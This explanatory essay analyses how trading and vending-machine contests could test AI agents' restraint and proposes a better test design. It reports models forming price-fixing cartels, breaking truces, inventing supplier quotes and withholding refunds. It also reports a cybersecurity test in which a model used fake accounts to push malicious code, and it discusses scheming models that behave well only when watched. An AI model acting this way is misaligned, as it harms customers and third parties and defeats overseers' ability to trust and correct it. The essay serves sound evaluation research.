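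Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

In one run, the model described price-fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Despite colluding, it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

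In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in Arena with a record profit of $11,182, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol started the misconduct when it persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them. GPT-5.5 had never accepted a price-fixing proposal, so a company's next model may behave quite differently from its last.

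TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes in negotiations with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

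The broken truces are evidence that Opus 5 deceived its competitors, but they are a poor measure of harm to customers. A seller that secretly undercuts a cartel lowers prices for customers, and a seller that refuses to join one cannot break a truce. The invented quotes and missing refunds are less ambiguous.

These comparisons show how different models behaved when told to maximise profit, but not how much of the misconduct came from that instruction. To measure that, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without an added rule against price-fixing and lying, while keeping the threat of shutdown the same.

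### Models that know it is a simulation

Experiments with simulated money leave out some frictions of a real market, such as unfilled orders. For experiments on misconduct, a bigger problem is that the model may realise it can't hurt anyone. According to Manthorpe, Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer and reasoned that customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

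Using real money would not by itself solve this problem, because a model may not know that the money is real. The models in Alpha Arena may not have been told, and a model that isn't told could lose everything while believing the contest was an exercise. A model in a simulation could also behave honestly because it thinks the customers are real.

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, so it did not treat the simulation as permission for everything. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the acts that are easiest to detect rather than the most harmful ones. Alternatively, it may have refused because the term "insurance fraud" clearly names a crime, while a pricing agreement can pass for ordinary business.

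An experimenter could test the effect of this awareness by running two versions of the same business, one with customers who seem real and one with a statement that everything is simulated. If the models formed cartels equally often in both, awareness that nobody would get hurt could not explain the cartels. The comparison would work only if the models treated the first version as real, and their written output may not show whether they did.

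## What the contests can show about restraint

In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, a model could make money by fixing prices. The trading contests offered few such opportunities. Most acts that would alarm an account's owner, such as moving the money elsewhere or betting far above a limit, were either impossible or allowed.

### Five conditions for a test of restraint

A contest tests restraint if it meets five conditions:

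1. The agent can do something that its instructions forbid.
2. The forbidden act would help the agent reach its goal. It takes no restraint to decline a forbidden trade that would probably lose money.
3. The agent can expect the act to succeed. If it expects the software to reject an order, it has no reason to send it, whatever it would do otherwise.
4. Observers can tell a breach from a mistake. When GPT-5.4 exceeded the 15% limit in LiveMACE, its reasoning contained bad arithmetic but no decision to ignore the limit.
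5. The result survives a change of prompt. If an agent respects a limit in one wording and ignores it in another with the same meaning, its good conduct depends on the wording.

The insider-trading experiment by Onyame and colleagues came fairly close to meeting all five. The agents could trade on the tip and profit from it, and those that later denied knowing about the merger can hardly have done so by accident. The researchers also varied the instructions and the risk of getting caught. The trading contests did much worse:

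| Condition | Alpha Arena, first season | Prediction Arena | DX Terminal Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act possible | Hardly: a model could only ignore its own exit plan | Hardly: software blocked oversized bets, borrowing and transfers | Partly: an agent could depart from a user's strategy but not withdraw money |
| Act would pay | Sometimes, if closing early secured a gain | Sometimes, if a bigger bet had been possible | Unclear, because users' instructions differed |
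| Agent can expect success | Yes, for an early close | No, if the model knew about the checks | Yes for departures from a strategy, no for enforced limits |
| Breach distinguishable from a mistake | Rarely: GPT-5 had trouble interpreting its own plan | Unknown: no count of blocked orders | Rarely: agents invented rules and misread limits |
| Result survives a change of prompt | Doubtful: trivial changes altered the trading | Untested | Doubtful: new wording cut invented rules from 57% to 3% of decisions to sell |

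The one possible breach in Alpha Arena is debatable, because the published parts of Nof1's prompt did not forbid models from changing their exit plans.

In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues blocked almost every form of misconduct in advance. The agents could not manipulate the market either, since the researchers considered their positions too small to move prices materially. These precautions were sensible, but they left very little misconduct for the contest to detect.

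DX Terminal Pro came closest to testing restraint, because its software would carry out many trades that went against a user's written strategy. But the user who set an agent's rules also largely set its goal, so breaking a rule rarely had a clear benefit.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model is either restrained, and never breaks a rule, or unrestrained, and breaks one with probability 0.3 each time it has the chance. An observer initially considers the two equally likely.

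If breaking the rule is impossible, both kinds of model will never break it, so the observer should still put the probability at 50%. A longer record doesn't help, so DX Terminal Pro's 7.5 million decisions are no evidence about whether its agents would have withdrawn users' money if they could.

Now suppose the model has 20 real chances. A restrained model still scores zero, but an unrestrained one does so with a probability of only 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model with a clean record is unrestrained is

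(0.5 × 0.0008) ÷ (0.5 × 0.0008 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%.

Even an observer who was 90% sure at the start that the model was unrestrained would end up at 0.7%.

This evidence disappears again if an unrestrained model acts only when it expects to succeed. The next table uses the same 20 chances and probability of 0.3, but varies how many of the chances look promising to the model.

| Chances in which the model expects success | Probability of a clean record if unrestrained | Probability that a model with a clean record is unrestrained |
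|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.028 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

If a model expects the software to block a forbidden order, or expects someone to notice it, then not placing the order is weak evidence of restraint, even if the organiser has left the order possible.

The calculation also treats the 20 chances as independent, but decisions in one account seldom are. Suppose an unrestrained model decides at the start either to take every chance, with 30% probability, or to take none, with 70% probability. It then has a clean record 70% of the time, so seeing one lowers the observer's estimate that the model is unrestrained only from 50% to 41%. Twenty separate accounts with one chance each would be much better evidence than one account with 20.

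### What long runs can reveal

Bad conduct is easier to interpret than good conduct. A restrained model would not knowingly break a rule, so even one clear breach is strong evidence that a model lacks restraint. This is the best argument for running long contests in which the software would execute trades that the rules forbid.

A cybersecurity test shows how much permissions matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's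 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models.

If AISI had cut off the internet, the model could not have reached the developer, and its record would have looked much better. With internet access, a model that misbehaves at a rate of nine in 43 runs has less than a 1% chance of completing 20 runs without an incident.

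Trading contests could expose milder failures. An agent that loses a third of its money over several weeks might start to exceed a written limit on its stakes. It might also raise its stakes after each loss despite instructions to keep them constant, or misreport the losses to its user. A short test that starts the agent with a full balance could miss such behaviour.

In the DXAP records, agents stated a stop-loss and a profit target for about 83% of the positions they opened. Barton and colleagues found no abandoned plans in 131 exits from positions with both orders attached. If agents abandoned 5% of such plans, there would be only about a 1 in 800 chance of finding none in 131 exits. But Barton and colleagues attribute this to the order software, so less disciplined agents might have had the same record.

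DXAP also shows how easily a software fault can be mistaken for misconduct. In one 48-hour period, an error in the system's quota left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Someone who saw only the trades might have concluded that the agents had neglected their stop-losses.

In one of the group's model comparisons, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the system marked them as delivered. An agent could therefore honestly report an action that never happened. To test honesty, researchers have to compare an agent's report with both the trades and what the agent saw.

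### Does high leverage show recklessness?

Whether a trader is reckless depends on which risks the owner of the money wanted to avoid. In Alpha Arena, Nof1 allowed leverage, encouraged large positions and made profit the only goal, so the 20x bets that some spectators took as a sign of recklessness may have been risks it was willing to take.

Taken literally, that goal can favour very dangerous bets. Suppose each bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. If a model starts with $10,000 and bets its whole account five times in a row, its expected balance is about $24,900 (10,000 × 1.2⁵), more than any smaller stakes would give, but it has a 92% chance of losing everything. A model that bets this way is following its instruction to maximise profit, and most of the blame belongs to whoever left the risk of ruin out of that instruction.

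Even if Nof1 also asked for risk-adjusted returns, as Bitcoin Magazine reported, the 20x bets would be poor judgment rather than rule-breaking.

A cautious trader can be bad at following rules. GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low in the Hong Kong currency contest, but it broke a hard rule in nearly a third of its rounds in LiveMACE. The two harnesses differed, so this doesn't prove that caution and rule-following are unrelated. Inferring rule-breaking from leverage would require evidence that the models with the most leverage also break more rules in a separate test.

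### Does real money make the test real to the model?

Zhang and colleagues write that Prediction Arena shows how models behave "under real financial pressure". Whoever supplied the money bore the losses, which reached the model only as numbers in a prompt.

A model can be completely wrong about whether its actions have real consequences. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. A model that believed its instructions would have had no reason to think it was harming anyone, so these incidents are weaker evidence of bad intentions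 than the real break-ins might suggest.

The opposite problem is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of the evaluation. Having the models trade real money would not settle such a dispute.

### Does good behaviour carry over to bigger temptations?

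An agent might pass a test that meets all five conditions and still misbehave when it has more to gain. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the most extreme version of this problem, in which an AI could cause humans to lose control permanently. He calls situations where the AI has that option "dangerous inputs" and the rest "safe" ones.

Developers can train and test an AI only on safe inputs. They then have to rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous inputs, and if it doesn't, they can't try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

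He considers scheming the hardest part of the problem. A scheming model behaves well in tests so that people will trust it with more power. Because it tries to act just as a safe model would, researchers who study only its behaviour will struggle to tell the two apart. The scheming model is the one in the calculation above that expects success in none of its 20 chances.

In a talk in September 2025, Carlsmith compared an AI to an office worker who could embezzle from an employer. Security makes the theft less likely to succeed and the law punishes it, so the employer doesn't rely only on the worker's honesty. If the worker steals nothing, we can't tell from that alone how much honesty had to do with it. Carlsmith worries that these barriers will restrain AIs less as they become more powerful than people.

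Carlsmith also gives several reasons for optimism. He is confident that his friend Bob would not shoot him if handed a gun, although Bob has never had the chance. People often get such judgments right. But Carlsmith's trust in Bob draws on long experience of human beings, and he adds that Bob would not want to go to prison. Both reasons for trust may be weaker or missing for a new kind of AI.

Researchers can make up for some of that missing experience, because they can test AIs far more thoroughly than they can test people. They can put the same model through an enormous range of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how each kind of training alters its behaviour. Carlsmith thinks people might come to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to turn down a chance to take over the world. Testing works better on models that misbehave from habit or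 confusion than on a scheming model that recognises the tests.

Another reply is that an AI's good behaviour has to carry over only to the situations it will face. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that even an AI with alien motives could follow instructions safely in those situations. The essay criticises a central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

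Small misdeeds are also uncertain evidence of larger ones. Carlsmith points out that an AI that cheats on its tasks won't necessarily try to seize power. Similarly, the cartels in Andon Labs' simulation are a reason not to let those models set prices unsupervised, but they don't show that the models would do something catastrophic.

The replies are more persuasive for ordinary trading than for a takeover, because a firm can afford some failures. It can raise an agent's account from $10,000 to $20,000, check the results, and lower it again. An agent could still fool the firm by behaving well until it controls a much larger sum, so the increases should be small enough that the firm can afford a betrayal at any step.

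Carlsmith says in his talk that introducing a more capable AI and giving it new powers at the same time is more dangerous than first testing it while its options are limited. A trading firm could take this precaution by keeping its old spending limits for a while after switching to a new model.

### Safety from limited capability and safety from alignment

A model may do no harm because it can't or because it won't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Misalignment means having aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

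METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but its main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the success of alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

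The reason for a model's restraint matters because capabilities keep growing. If a model is safe only because it can't get around a control, a more capable successor may not be safe. Restraint that comes from alignment could last longer, but developers would still have to check for it in each new model.

A model in a trading contest may leave its user's money in the account because it lacks permission to move it, because it isn't skilled enough to get around that restriction, or because it is unwilling to take it. The record is equally clean in all three cases. Only unwillingness would protect a user who later gave a more capable model wider permissions.

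### A contest that would test restraint safely

A small change would turn Prediction Arena into a test of restraint. Its software already prevents a model from staking more than 15% of its account on a single market. The organisers could keep that limit and add a written rule against staking more than 10%. A model with $10,000 could then break the rule by staking more than $1,000 and up to $1,500, but the software would still block any larger stake.

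The organisers could make breaking the written limit profitable by offering some contracts of their own with known odds. They could use Zhang and colleagues' example, a 60-cent contract with a 90% chance of paying $1. The expected profit is $500 at the written limit and $750 at the enforced one, so breaking the rule would earn an extra $250 on average. Running some agents without the written rule would show whether the model stakes more than 10% when it is allowed to.

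The prompt should state truthfully that the software accepts stakes of up to 15%, so the model can expect a breach to go through. Different groups of agents could also learn that someone reviews every trade, one trade in 20, or none until the contest ends. If breaches are more common when reviews are rarer, the model's good conduct depends partly on the risk of detection.

To rule out mistakes, the organisers could first have each model calculate the largest permitted stake for several account balances. In half of the runs, the software could respond to any order above the 10% limit by stating the largest permitted stake and asking the model to confirm. A model that had miscalculated could then correct the order, but one that confirmed it would be knowingly breaking the rule. The other runs would omit this warning, because it might make the model think someone was watching.

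Testing several wordings of the rule, with repeated runs of each, would show whether the result depends on the prompt. Differences due to chance can be large. Barton and colleagues found a spread of about $3,500 between the results of groups of agents with identical prompts.

Some agents could trade real money and others simulated money, with each prompt truthfully saying which. If the two groups differed in how often they committed breaches, that would suggest that the models' beliefs about whether the money is real affect their behaviour. Because the organisers control the odds of their own contracts, they could also let chance decide which agents lose money early on, then compare how much the lucky and unlucky groups bet afterwards. At the end of each week, every agent would report its losses and any breaches to the account's owner, and the organisers would check the report against the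 information the agent had received.

A model that breaks a rule at 1% of its opportunities has an 82% chance of getting through 20 opportunities without a breach. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the organisers would need about 300 opportunities without a breach (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), preferably in separate accounts.

The contest would be safe mainly because only the organisers would bear the losses from a breach. Tests involving insider tips, price manipulation or contact with strangers should use closed simulations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

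A model that turns down an extra $250 might still accept $250,000. The organisers could raise the potential gain by using larger accounts or widening the gap between the written and enforced limits, but only as far as they could afford the possible losses.
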